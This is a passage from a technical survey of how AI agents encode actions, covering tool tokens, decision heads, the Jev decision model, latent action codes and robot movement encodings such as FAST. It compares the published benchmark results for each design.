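| One tool | 88.5% | 91.2% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Several tools, one category | 84.0% | 89.8% | 45.1% | 44.0% |
| Several tools, different categories | 81.0% | 88.0% | 36.3% | 52.2% |

ToolWeaver chose tools better than ToolGen in every row, but it completed many more tasks only in the last one. The percentages in that row are consistent with a group of 61 tasks, so the lead is about ten tasks. ToolGen's developers had reported 47.5% for the same group under a different evaluation. Using that figure would make the gap much smaller.

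ToolWeaver did slightly worse than ToolGen in some comparisons, by a few tasks at most. It completed slightly fewer tasks that needed several tools from one category. On such tasks from categories missing from the training data, its answers beat GPT-4o-mini's 35.5% of the time, compared with 37.9% for ToolGen. When both systems searched only the right part of the collection, ToolGen's first choice on the hardest requests was right 87% of the time and ToolWeaver's 86%.

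Writing two tokens instead of one raised the time to name a tool from 108 to 128 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the time a web request takes. It also reduced memory use by 0.7 gigabytes. Using four codebooks instead of two made tool choices more accurate but took 183 milliseconds. Larger codebooks made the choices worse. With about 10,000 codes in total, fewer tools shared a code, and the model had less to learn from.

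Choosing remains the weak point. When ToolWeaver failed on the hardest tasks, its first mistake was a wrong tool in 95% of cases.

### What the model forgets

Training a model on tool codes can damage its other abilities. Fang and colleagues measured this with six general tests and with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

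| | Llama-3-8B before training | ToolGen | ToolWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 62.2% | 23.5% | 41.9% |
| Average of six tests | 66.8% | 43.9% | 58.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.3 | 104.5 | 25.4 |

MMLU's multiple-choice questions have four options each, so ToolGen did no better than guessing. ToolWeaver kept much more of the original model's ability, but still lost 20 points on MMLU and became far worse at predicting ordinary text. It summarised news articles almost as well as the original model, which suggests the damage is uneven.

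Much of the loss probably comes from retraining the entire model on hundreds of thousands of examples that are almost entirely about tools. Fang and colleagues attribute it to the number of new tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ToolWeaver adds fewer than a twentieth as many as ToolGen. ToolTok, which adds a few dozen tokens at most and uses far less data, lost only two to three points on a test of visual facts. Hao and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged, though this slightly reduced accuracy.

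A developer who needs both skills can keep the original model for conversation and use the retrained one only to pick tools, but this requires running two models.

### Tokens for moving around a screen

The screen agents described earlier specify a click as a pair of pixel coordinates. ToolTok replaces these with a cursor that the model moves step by step. Twelve tokens move the cursor, one for each combination of four directions and three distances (500, 150 and 30 pixels). Other tokens click, scroll, go back, or mark the start and end of typed text.

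To reach a button 710 pixels to the right, the agent moves right by 500, then 150, then 30 twice, and clicks. After every move, the harness draws the cursor on a new screenshot, so the model can see how far the cursor still has to go. The model never has to work out a position in numbers, and the harness doesn't have to convert coordinates between image sizes, but one click now takes five model runs.

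Wang and colleagues first taught the model the tokens' meanings with artificial exercises, such as questions about what a token does, and then trained it on real screenshots. Because each action token follows a long stretch of reasoning, they weighted errors on action tokens 20 times as heavily as errors on other tokens. Training on easy screenshots before hard ones reached 91.8% on ScreenSpot, compared with 84.1% for mixing them.

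The fairest results come from the two tests that the team didn't train on. The movement tokens helped a small model considerably on these tests, although a larger model using ordinary coordinates did better on both. On a simplified version of Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, the finished 4-billion-parameter ToolTok model scored 42.5%. Its base model scored 26.4% and a 235-billion-parameter version scored 50.5%, both using coordinates. On ScreenSpot-v2, ToolTok scored 89.5%, compared with 86.4% for its base model, 91.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 92.4% for one with 235 billion.

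### Tokens that encode which tool can follow which

Some tools only make sense after others. The shop's agent, for example, has to look up an order before refunding it. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) represents such rules as a graph, with an arrow from each tool to those that can follow it, and trains the model's tool tokens to reflect the arrows.

Each tool has one token, with starting values based on the tool's name and description. The model first learns to match small steps of a task with tools. It then trains on valid sequences of tool tokens, learning at each token to score the tools that can come next above a sample of other tools, including tools that can only come before. Next, it learns to write whole plans for requests.

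In the last stage, the model writes its own plans, including mistakes. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the list of steps and the correct plan, produces better probabilities for each next tool, and training moves the model's own probabilities towards these. Without this stage, the model would be trained only on correct plans and poorly prepared to continue after an error.

Gao and colleagues tested plans on four collections of tasks, counting a plan as correct only if every tool matched. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRAFT got 42% to 75% right, depending on the collection, compared with 33% to 68% for ToolGen's method and 5% to 16% for simple prompting. But the prompted model had no training on these tasks, so that gap is weak evidence of what the tokens themselves contribute. GTool, a trained method that keeps the tools in the prompt, got 12% to 57%, and with another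 model it beat ToolGen on one collection. Removing the graph from GRAFT lowered accuracy by about two points on the two collections where the team tested this.

GRAFT never named a nonexistent tool, because it could output only tool tokens. Masking a model's ordinary text output so that it can produce only valid tool names gives the same guarantee. GRAFT's plans contain no arguments, and the model writes the entire plan before any tool runs, so it can't change the plan if, for example, an order lookup shows that the customer has already had a refund.

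### Merged tokens for repeated text

In a refund call of thirty tokens, the tool's name might take up four, so replacing it with one token saves only three. The braces, field names and quotation marks remain. *AgentVocab*, a method from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, shortens this repetitive text by turning common patterns in tool calls and results into single tokens. For example, `{"order_id": ` might become one token. On standard tests, the method made agents about a fifth faster, and they performed about as well as before.

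Merged tokens stand for pieces of text, and the harness can turn them back into the usual JSON before parsing. The model can still use a new tool from its description, even if none of the tool's field names has a merged token. *AdaptiVocab* (Nakash, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used merged tokens for specialised subjects and cut the number of tokens by more than 25% without a loss of quality. For a team that mainly wants speed, merging tokens is a smaller change than inventing action tokens, although it still requires retraining the model.

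### Existing words as labels

*Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) tests how much it helps to label actions with words the model already knows. It covers 114 tasks in five simulated environments, but only two have discrete actions. One simulates a household robot with 70 skills, such as picking up an apple, and the other is BabyAI, a simple grid world.

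The same actions were labelled in three ways. The model could write ordinary words, such as "pick apple", which takes two existing tokens, or arbitrary digits, such as "5 3". It could also use a new, untrained output layer with one score per action.

| Label | Household robot | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing words | 51% | 40% |
| New output layer | 42% | 32% |
| Arbitrary digits | 37% | 29% |

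Using words also made learning faster. In the household tasks, where the model learned by trial and error, performance levelled off after 20 million steps with words, but took up to 70 million with the new layer. Training with words worked only with a mask that limited the model to valid skills. Without the mask, the model had to choose from about a billion two-token combinations of its 32,000-token vocabulary, and it learned nothing.

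The result is good evidence against arbitrary labels but weaker evidence against action tokens. Szot and colleagues used a single base model and didn't add new tokens for discrete actions. The closest equivalent they tested was a new layer trained from scratch. The ToolTok comparison suggests that a new token might do better if its embedding started as a scaled-up average of the embeddings for "pick" and "apple".

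Fang and colleagues compared names with tokens and got mixed results. A model that wrote ToolBench tools' ordinary names chose the right tool slightly more often than one with a token per tool, but it completed only 16% of the hardest tasks, while the token model completed 36%. It is unclear why better choices led to fewer finished tasks. Fang and colleagues point out that names can be vague or ambiguous, and many probably are in a collection of 47,000 tools from many companies. A shop with 200 carefully named tools is more like the household robot.

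### New tools, and why products still use text

A model can use a new tool as soon as it has the tool's description, but it needs training examples before it can use a new action token. Hao and colleagues measured how many examples it needs in a test with 30 database queries as tools.

| Examples per tool | Real examples | Examples written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 36% |
| 20 | 90% | 46% |
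| 40 | 95% | 52% |

Real examples work well, but a new tool has none, so its developer would have to start with artificial ones. A current model would probably write better examples than ChatGPT did in 2023.

Shared codes could make adding tools easier, since a new health calculator could take the existing health code and an unused second code, without any new tokens. Fang and colleagues didn't test that. They did test single-tool requests whose tools were missing from the training data but already had codes when training began. ToolWeaver completed 54.9% of these requests and ToolGen completed 45.4%. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model that read tool descriptions found by a search program, completed 53.2%.

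Tools also change. If the shop starts allowing customers to reverse a refund, a developer can correct one sentence in a description. The meaning of an action token is in the model's weights, so changing that meaning would require more training. Removing a tool is easier, because the software can mask its token.

These problems are worse for a company that sells access to a general-purpose model. Thousands of customers share the model, and each has different tools, some from MCP servers that can change their tool lists at any time. Every customer would have to supply training examples, and the company would have to load the right rows for each request. Text descriptions avoid these problems. With strict mode and tool search, they also provide what were two of the main advantages of action tokens, correct names and short prompts.

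Commercial models reserve tokens for things that are the same for every customer, such as the marker that ends a function call. Some actions, such as the functions of a phone or the movements of a cursor, also stay the same for years and come up constantly, so a developer can justify training tokens for them. Robot designers also use tokens for the movements of an arm, which have no ordinary names that a model could write instead.

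## Choosing actions with a separate decision head

A decision head is an output layer that chooses actions separately from the model's vocabulary. The model writes text until it has to act, and then the decision head scores only the actions available at that moment. This can be fast, and it gives each action a probability that software can read directly. Some researchers also argue that agents learn better this way because writing actions as text hinders training.

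### The interference argument

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, make the argument in roughly these steps:

1. An agent that writes its actions as text uses text generation for two jobs, reasoning and controlling other systems.
2. In training, the two jobs interfere with each other.
3. Agents should therefore choose their actions outside the text vocabulary.

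Text agents use one output layer both to choose actions and to write text, but this may not be much of a problem. Picking `issue_refund` from a list has little in common with writing prose, whereas an email or a shell command is itself text, and models' training data contains many examples of both.

Training an agent to act and preserving its language could interfere with each other. Rewarding an agent for good refund decisions also changes the weights it uses for ordinary language. To protect the language, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model's token probabilities close to their original values. But the penalty also applies to the tokens of a function call, so it may make the agent learn to act more slowly. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are.

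Even if interference is serious, a team can address it without a decision head. Hao and colleagues kept the model's existing weights fixed and trained only the rows for their new tools. A team can also use separate models for conversation and for picking actions. A decision head is worth building only if it does better than these simpler options.

### Calculator buttons in place of text

In ExpA (short for "expanded action space"), a design by Yue and colleagues, the model starts by generating ordinary text. Besides its usual tokens, it can choose a routing action such as `calculate`, which opens a tool. It can then choose only that tool's actions, which for `calculate` are the buttons of a calculator. Pressing "=" returns the result and switches the model back to ordinary text.

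One test problem is to write an equation that uses 2900, 1205, 5911 and 4 to make −4212. The model might open the calculator, enter 2900 − 1205 − 5911 and get −4216. That is 4 too low, so it adds the remaining 4.

ExpA is close to the action tokens of the previous section, since each action is an extra row in the output matrix. But the softmax covers only the actions available in the current tool, and the model never has to read a new symbol, because the software adds an ordinary description, such as the word "calculate", to the transcript after each choice. The action's row starts as a copy of that word's row, so an untrained model is about as likely to choose `calculate` as to write "calculate".

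A model that has never used a calculator may still not open one. This is a problem for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the outputs of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse-than-average attempts less likely. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each, the successes get a weight of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

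The training method, EARL, addresses this by forcing trial calls. It copies each ordinary attempt, cuts the copy off at some point, and forces the model to open the calculator there and continue. It prefers points where the model was already likely to write "calculate", such as after "To solve it, first". If every ordinary attempt at the task failed, training uses the forced attempts instead and weights each by how much more reward it earned than the attempt it was copied from. Otherwise training proceeds as in GRPO.

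### What the calculator tests found

Yue and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on four calculator tasks at once: the Countdown equation puzzle described above, long arithmetic expressions written partly in words, school word problems with enlarged numbers, and counting how often a digit occurs in a number. The text agents wrote their calculator calls between tags. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters.

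| Method | Arithmetic | Countdown | Counting digits | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text calls, worked examples, then GRPO | 56.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% | 34.2% |
| Text calls, instructions in the prompt, GRPO | 80.3% | 60.7% | 98.6% | 33.3% |
| Text calls, instructions, forced trial calls | 64.9% | 55.2% | 94.6% | 52.3% |
| ExpA with forced trial calls (EARL) | 78.1% | 84.3% | 98.7% | 53.7% |

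A text agent beat EARL on arithmetic, including with the 3-billion-parameter model, where the best text agent scored 70.8% and EARL scored 69.2%. An arithmetic question needs one correctly entered expression, and the calculator's results don't change the plan. EARL's advantage was largest on Countdown, where each result should influence the next attempt.

EARL differs from an ordinary text agent in both its actions and its training, so Yue and colleagues also varied these separately on Countdown.

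| Training | Text calls | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.16% | 75.10% |
| With forced trial calls | 67.23% | 80.09% |

The bottom row is the paper's best evidence because it compares two agents with the same training. Changing only the action space raised accuracy from 67.23% to 80.09%. Forced trial calls added 5 to 9 points, less than the separate actions did.

On the word problems, by contrast, most of the gain came from forced trial calls, which raised the 7-billion-parameter text agent from 33.3% to 52.3%. Separate actions added only another 1.4 points, or eight questions out of 579.

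Changing the action space also added a mask that lets ExpA press only valid buttons inside the calculator, while a text agent can write anything between its tags. Masking alone greatly improved some models' function calls in Li and colleagues' tests, so it may account for part of the 13-point gain on Countdown. It would have been useful to also compare ExpA with a text agent whose calculator calls were masked.

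The evidence for interference itself is weaker. On Countdown, the text agent with forced trial calts often entered numbers that weren't in the puzzle, 0.74 times per attempt on average, whereas EARL almost never did. Yue and colleagues suggest interference as a plausible cause. But the text agent trained with plain GRPO also used one vocabulary for both jobs, and it never made this mistake. It planned poorly instead, making about 15 calculator calls per attempt, compared with EARL's 11, and mostly trying one combination after another.

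In a second experiment, the agent had to sort hidden numbers labelled with letters. It could compare two numbers or swap them, and its reward depended on the final order and on not wasting moves. EARL sorted four numbers correctly every time after only about 70 training steps. It averaged 1.92 swaps, the theoretical minimum, and 5.7 comparisons, compared with 4.7 for the best possible procedure. The text agent trained with GRPO averaged 2.08 swaps and 6.1 comparisons. With five numbers, EARL made mistakes too, but it was still more than 10 points ahead of the best text agent.

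These are small, artificial tasks with a handful of actions. The models all came from one family, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. Larger models write valid calls more reliably, so they may have less to gain. ExpA's list of actions is also fixed, so adding a tool requires new rows and more training.

### Scoring actions from their descriptions

In September 2026, a team with several of the same members removed the fixed list. *Dyad* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, the action encoder, to the language model. The encoder turns an action's description into a vector of the same length as the language model's internal state, and the dot product of the two vectors is the action's score.

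When the language model generates a special token that means "act now", the software computes

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Zq)_a$$

where $q$ is the model's internal state and $Z$ has one row for each available action, namely that action's vector. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose a customer has asked for a refund on a broken lamp and the agent has already looked up the order, so that $q = (2, 1)$. After the refund, the transcript is longer and the internal state has changed to $(-1, 1)$.

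| Action | Vector | Score before refund | Probability | Score after refund | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | (1, −1) | 1 | 9% | −2 | 2% |
| `issue_refund` | (1, 1) | 3 | 67% | 0 | 12% |
| `send_email` | (0, 2) | 2 | 24% | 2 | 87% |

The three action vectors depend on the tool descriptions, not the conversation, so the software can compute them once and reuse them at every step. To add `cancel_order`, it encodes the new description and adds its vector as a fourth row.

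The savings have limits. The encoder processes each action's definition together with the descriptions of the other actions, so changing one description means encoding the whole list again. The descriptions also remain in the language model's prompt, so storing the vectors doesn't shorten it.

The decision head chooses only the name of the action. After it picks `issue_refund`, for example, the software writes that name into the transcript and the language model generates the arguments as ordinary text, so the order number can still be wrong.

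Training has two stages. Zhan and colleagues first had GPT-5.5 write 1,050 short situations, each with 4 to 10 possible actions and one right choice. These taught the encoder to produce vectors comparable with the language model's internal state. Reinforcement learning on interactive tasks then trained the encoder and the language model together or, in some experiments, the encoder alone.

### How much Dyad helps

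Two of the test environments appear in many papers on agents. ALFWorld is a text-based household where the agent has to find, clean, heat or cool objects and put them somewhere. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a customer's instructions, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys it.

A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model succeeded on 45.7% of ALFWorld tasks before training. GRPO with actions written as text raised this to 85.0%, and GRPO with Dyad's decision head raised it to 90.9%. On WebShop, the figures were 33.4%, 73.4% and 75.2%. Most of the improvement came from GRPO training, and the head added 5.9 points on ALFWorld and 1.8 on WebShop.

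Zhan and colleagues also trained agents on one collection of tasks and tested them on others without further training. Three model sizes, two training collections, two training methods and four tests gave 48 comparisons between Dyad and agents that wrote their actions as text. Dyad did better in 41. The table shows the results for each test. τ²-bench simulates customer service, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs.

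| Test | Kinds of action per task | Comparisons won | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14 | 11 of 12 | 2.0 |
| WebShop | 2 | 10 of 12 | 1.7 |
| τ²-bench | 15 | 11 of 12 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 9 of 12 | 0.9 |

Three of Dyad's seven losses were on SWE-bench, where the agent's only action is a command line. The head has no alternatives to select from, since a softmax over one score always gives a probability of 100%. The outcome depends on the text of the command, which the language model writes.

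Dyad's nine wins on SWE-bench can't come from better choices of action either. Perhaps training with a separate head made the model better at writing code. Some of the difference is surely chance, because the team tested only 100 bugs, so a single bug changes a run's score by a full point.

The experiments with a frozen language model give a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. Only the action encoder was trained and only one action was available on SWE-bench, so the agent's behaviour there could change very little, but the scores of four models still moved by between −0.5 and +0.9 points. The average gain of 1.5 points over all 48 comparisons is probably real, since so many of them showed a gain, but a one-point gain in a single comparison is weak evidence of improvement.

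The frozen agents did surprisingly well on the other tests. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model after training on one of the two collections.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 33.4% | 62.2% |
| Whole model, actions as text | 52.7% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| Action encoder only | 48.8% | 35.0% | 64.2% |
| Action encoder and whole model | 53.8% | 36.3% | 64.9% |

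Training only the encoder did as well as or better than training the whole text agent on two of the three benchmarks, and it left the language model unchanged. This is the paper's most attractive result for a team that wants its agent to choose better but can't risk damaging its other abilities. However, it doesn't hold for every model. Llama-3.2-3B gained less than two points on ALFWorld and WebShop and lost slightly on τ²-bench.

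### Does training on actions damage language?

Zhan and colleagues also tested general abilities after training, and their results are better evidence on interference than the invented calculator numbers. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's results before and after training on ALFWorld with GRPO.

| | General knowledge | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.9% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
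| After training, actions as text | 70.7% | 35.1% | 58.3% |
| After training, with Dyad | 71.9% | 42.9% | 60.9% |

Training on ALFWorld or WebShop with actions written as text lowered all of these scores, for both model sizes and both training methods. Dyad scored higher in all 24 comparisons, though sometimes still below the original model. The losses were small. The drop of nearly five points on the mathematics test amounts to one or two of its 33 problems.

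So there is some interference, but how much depends on what the agent practises. Some general scores went up when text agents trained on programming problems instead of household tasks.

It's also unclear whether the separate head protects the language model's abilities. Dyad adds a whole second network, so training can change that network instead of the language model. A text agent with a similar number of extra weights might keep its abilities just as well. Until someone runs that comparison, the results more directly support giving the agent extra weights to store what it learns about actions than choosing actions outside the vocabulary.

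### Jev, a model that only decides

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, drops text output altogether. A program sends it some information, called the state, along with questions that have fixed answers. As TypeSafe's *Introduction* explains, there are three kinds of question. "Choice" picks an option from a list, "Score" places the state on a scale, and "Noul" returns the probability that a statement is true. For the shop, a request might look like this, in the format that Copes (2026) describes in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*:

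```json
{
  "model": "jev-latest",
  "state": {
    "message": "The lamp arrived broken. I'd like my money back.",
    "order": "1182, paid, delivered on Monday"
  },
  "questions": {
    "next_action": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "What should the shop do next?",
      "criteria": {
        "issue_refund": "Return the customer's money",
        "send_email": "Ask the customer for more information",
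        "hand_over": "Pass the case to a person"
      }
    },
    "damaged": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Does the customer report damage?"
    }
  }
}
```

Jev might return `issue_refund` with a probability of 0.88, the probabilities of the other two options, and 0.99 for the question about damage. It answers each question independently, and ordinary code then determines what to do with the numbers. The options can change with every request, and each question can have up to 255, according to Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026).

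TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev works. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev 10,000 requests and studied how its response times changed. He infers that Jev is a language model that reads the state once, processes all the questions in parallel and converts its internal state directly into probabilities. That would make it similar to Dyad without the text, but TypeSafe hasn't confirmed his account.

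In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), the company's founder, claims that the company's model responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, 40 to 200 times faster than frontier language models on suitable questions. He also claims that it can't hallucinate and that its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

Independent tests confirm that Jev is fast, but by a smaller margin than the company claims. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven published political science studies, with tasks such as deciding whether a tweet is about content moderation. Jev took 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, while OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna took 0.75 to 1.04, so Jev was roughly three to nine times faster. The company compares Jev with models that may reason for minutes, whereas Luna answered these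 questions in about four tokens.

Jev wasn't cheaper than Luna at OpenAI's batch prices, which require customers to accept a wait of up to a day. Jev charges nothing for output, but it counts the question and every option as input, and billed up to 3.3 times as many input tokens as Luna. Against OpenAI's prices for immediate answers, Jev was cheaper on six of the seven tasks.

Jev's accuracy depends heavily on the task. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests it came close to both language models overall, but on tweets from 2023 it was right 76% of the time, compared with 84% for Luna. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) tested how well models recognise whether a writer supports or opposes something. On one dataset, Jev scored 77.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 78.1, but GPT-5.6 cost about fifty times as much. On another, Jev was 15 points behind.

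Rankings can hide such differences. JevBench, a test for models of this kind, gives equal weight to intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) ranked Jev first out of 21 systems, with scores of 90 for intelligence and 83 for calibration. GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher on both (97 and 90) but came eleventh because it cost six times as much.

Zhan and colleagues also used JevBench, testing on a public subset of 231 decisions. A 4-billion-parameter model with Dyad got 83.5% right without reasoning and 86.2% with it, compared with 85.0% for Jev. The 1.2-point lead is about three decisions, so the two are level. On ALFWorld, where each choice depends on earlier ones, Dyad did better than Jev on all six types of task. But Dyad was trained with reinforcement learning on interactive tasks and could reason in text before choosing.

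### How far to trust Jev's probabilities

In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. For 6% of messages, it gave the right category a probability of exactly zero. Islam also cites a test in which a user had Jev predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose a one every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time.

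Jev can also be underconfident. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) found that its probabilities weren't extreme enough on police reports of car crashes. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) explains why no vendor can guarantee calibration for every customer. Suppose two shops receive the same message, "Where is my money?" At one, most people who write this are waiting for a refund, and at the other, most have been charged twice. Jev gives both shops the same probabilities, which can't be right for both. Molas recommends treating the probabilities as scores and adjusting them with the customer's own data. In Islam's test, 50 labelled messages were enough to cut the calibration error by about a third.

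Language models do no better on the whole. Denney and DiGiuseppe found Jev better calibrated than Luna on all eight tasks they compared, but not consistently better than the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 using its token probabilities and by 0.122 using the probabilities it wrote out.

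Jev can't return an option the program didn't offer, and only in that sense is it true that it can't hallucinate. It can still pick a bad option with great confidence. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, the blogger backnotprop (2026) gave it a straight and showed it the opponent's cards, which made a flush, a stronger hand. In all five trials, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had.

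The blogger's program had already worked out the rank of Jev's own hand, but Jev still had to recognise the opponent's flush and compare the two hands in one pass, without writing out any intermediate steps. TypeSafe advises developers to split questions that need extended reasoning into smaller ones and combine the answers in code. For the shop, that means asking separately whether the item was damaged and whether the customer wants a refund. This works when the developer knows the steps in advance, but an agent often has to discover them.

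### Actions without names

Every action described so far has a name that a person chose. A latent action is an unnamed code that the model learns, and its meaning lies only in its effect on what the model does next.

CoLA, a 2025 design, learned such codes from ordinary text. One network assigned each token a code from a short list, based on the token and the text before it. Another learned to predict the token from the earlier text and the code. A third then learned to choose codes, and reinforcement learning could adjust this network while the one that produced the words stayed fixed. Like ExpA and Dyad, CoLA separates control from language, but its codes control the text being written. During reinforcement learning, the third network chooses among a few codes at each step instead of 100,000 or more tokens.

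The codes produce text, so an agent that acts on other systems would still issue a refund through a function call that a parser has to read. A harness can hold every `issue_refund` call for approval, but a similar rule for code 17 wouldn't make sense, because the same code can produce different words in different contexts. If codes also replaced written reasoning, reviewers would have less of the agent's reasoning to read.

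### Counting the tokens for a whole task

Decision heads and latent actions both promise shorter outputs, but a saving at one step can disappear over a whole task. The fair measure is the total number of tokens the model processes until the task is finished:

$$T = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\text{input}_t + \text{output}_t)$$

Suppose a text agent writes 100 tokens at each of 10 steps, and an agent with a decision head writes 70 tokens at each of 15 steps. The second agent's replies are 30% shorter, but it writes more in total: 1,050 tokens instead of 1,000. If the prompt at each step has 3,000 tokens, it also reads 45,000 tokens instead of 30,000.

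As training on programming problems progressed, Dyad's responses became much shorter than a text agent's, but it took more steps. On the other collection of tasks, it ended up with shorter responses and fewer steps, so it wrote less overall. On JevBench, when reasoning first, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 120 tokens per decision with Dyad and 103 without it.

An action's name is only a few tokens long, while the reasoning before it may take a hundred and the tool descriptions thousands.

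### What text still does better

The designs that move actions out of the vocabulary still depend on what the model learned from text. ExpA copies the rows of ordinary words to give its buttons a meaning. Dyad's action encoder is a pretrained model that reads descriptions, and Zhan and colleagues found that it did better with full tool definitions than with short descriptions. On WebShop, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 34.3% of tasks with definitions of about 400 tokens and on 29.9% with descriptions of about 150.

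More pretraining also helps more than a better way of choosing actions. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters completed 68% of ALFWorld tasks by writing its actions as text, without further training. The 4-billion-parameter model with Dyad reached at most 34% after training on other tasks. A team whose agent chooses badly should probably try a stronger model before changing the output layer.

Generating actions as text also handles names and arguments in the same way. With a decision head, the model still has to write arguments such as the order number, the amount and the wording of an email as text. On a command line, nearly everything else is text too.

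Adding a tool without training used to be the clearest advantage of text, but Dyad and Jev now allow it too. Text still avoids the work of setting up a decision head. Dyad needs access to the language model's internal state, which commercial services don't offer, so a team has to run an open-weight model and train an encoder to match it. Jev needs no training, but the shop would have to pay for a second model to write its emails. With an ordinary commercial model, the shop's programmers need only an afternoon to add a tool for exchanging broken lamps, because they just write the function and a few sentences that describe it.

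## Encoding robot movement as tokens

Moving a robot arm is harder to express in tokens than issuing a refund, which is a single choice from a list. Movement is continuous and fast, and it has many dimensions. A joint can take any angle within its range, and the arm's controller needs new values many times a second. An arm with seven values to set 50 times a second needs 350 numbers for each second of movement, and these numbers don't correspond to named actions like `issue_refund`.

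Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, produce these numbers. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai et al., 2025) defines them as models that generate actions from images and language and build on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. Given a camera image and the instruction "put the banana on the plate", a VLA outputs movements for the arm. Developers usually start with a model that can answer questions about pictures and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering the robot.

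Zhong and colleagues count eight kinds of output as action tokens, including written plans and program code. A model can write plans and code as ordinary text, but raw actions, the numbers that go to a robot arm's controller, need an encoding. Most encodings cover a chunk of one or two seconds of movement.

### Equal bins

Early VLAs such as RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) used the simplest encoding. It divides the range of each value into equal bins, usually 256, and gives each bin a token (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, *FAST*, 2025). Their developers overwrote the least used tokens in the vocabulary instead of adding new ones.

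If the software first scales every value to lie between −1 and 1, each of the 256 bins is 2/256, or about 0.008, wide. Decoding a token returns the middle of its bin, so the error is at most about 0.004. For an arm that can move 80 millimetres in either direction per step, the maximum error is about 0.3 millimetres.

The bigger problem is the number of tokens. Encoding seven values at 50 steps a second takes 350 tokens per second of movement. In one of Pertsch and colleagues' tests, a model with 2 billion parameters took about 750 milliseconds to generate 30 to 60 tokens. At that pace, 350 tokens would take more than four seconds, so the arm would be idle most of the time.

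Bins also make movement hard to learn when a robot takes many steps a second. An arm hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second, so each joint's next token is usually the same as its last, and a model can score well in training by copying it. Pertsch and colleagues showed this with a small model that had to draw a smooth curve through four points, with the same curves sampled at 25 to 800 steps. The error grew with the number of steps, until the model only repeated the first value. On real robots, models trained with bins made no progress at clearing a table at 20 steps a second or folding T-shirts at 50.

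### Compressing the movement first

FAST, the encoding that Pertsch and colleagues developed, compresses each second of movement before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. The transform describes a series of values as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. For $N$ values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the strength of wave $k$ is

$$X_k = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}$$

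where $c_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and every other $c_k = \sqrt{2/N}$.

Suppose a joint moves through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The strengths of the four waves that make up this movement are 0.5, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds, which gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Decoding these numbers gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, close to the original. Smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so in a longer series nearly all the rounded numbers are zero.

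FAST then puts the numbers for all joints in one row, slowest waves first, and applies byte-pair encoding, the method that builds a language model's vocabulary. Common runs of numbers, such as long strings of zeros, become single tokens. These are the average token counts for one second of movement, with both encodings at similar accuracy.

| Data | Values per step | Steps per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
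|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, simple kitchen tasks | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, varied tabletop tasks | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts with two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

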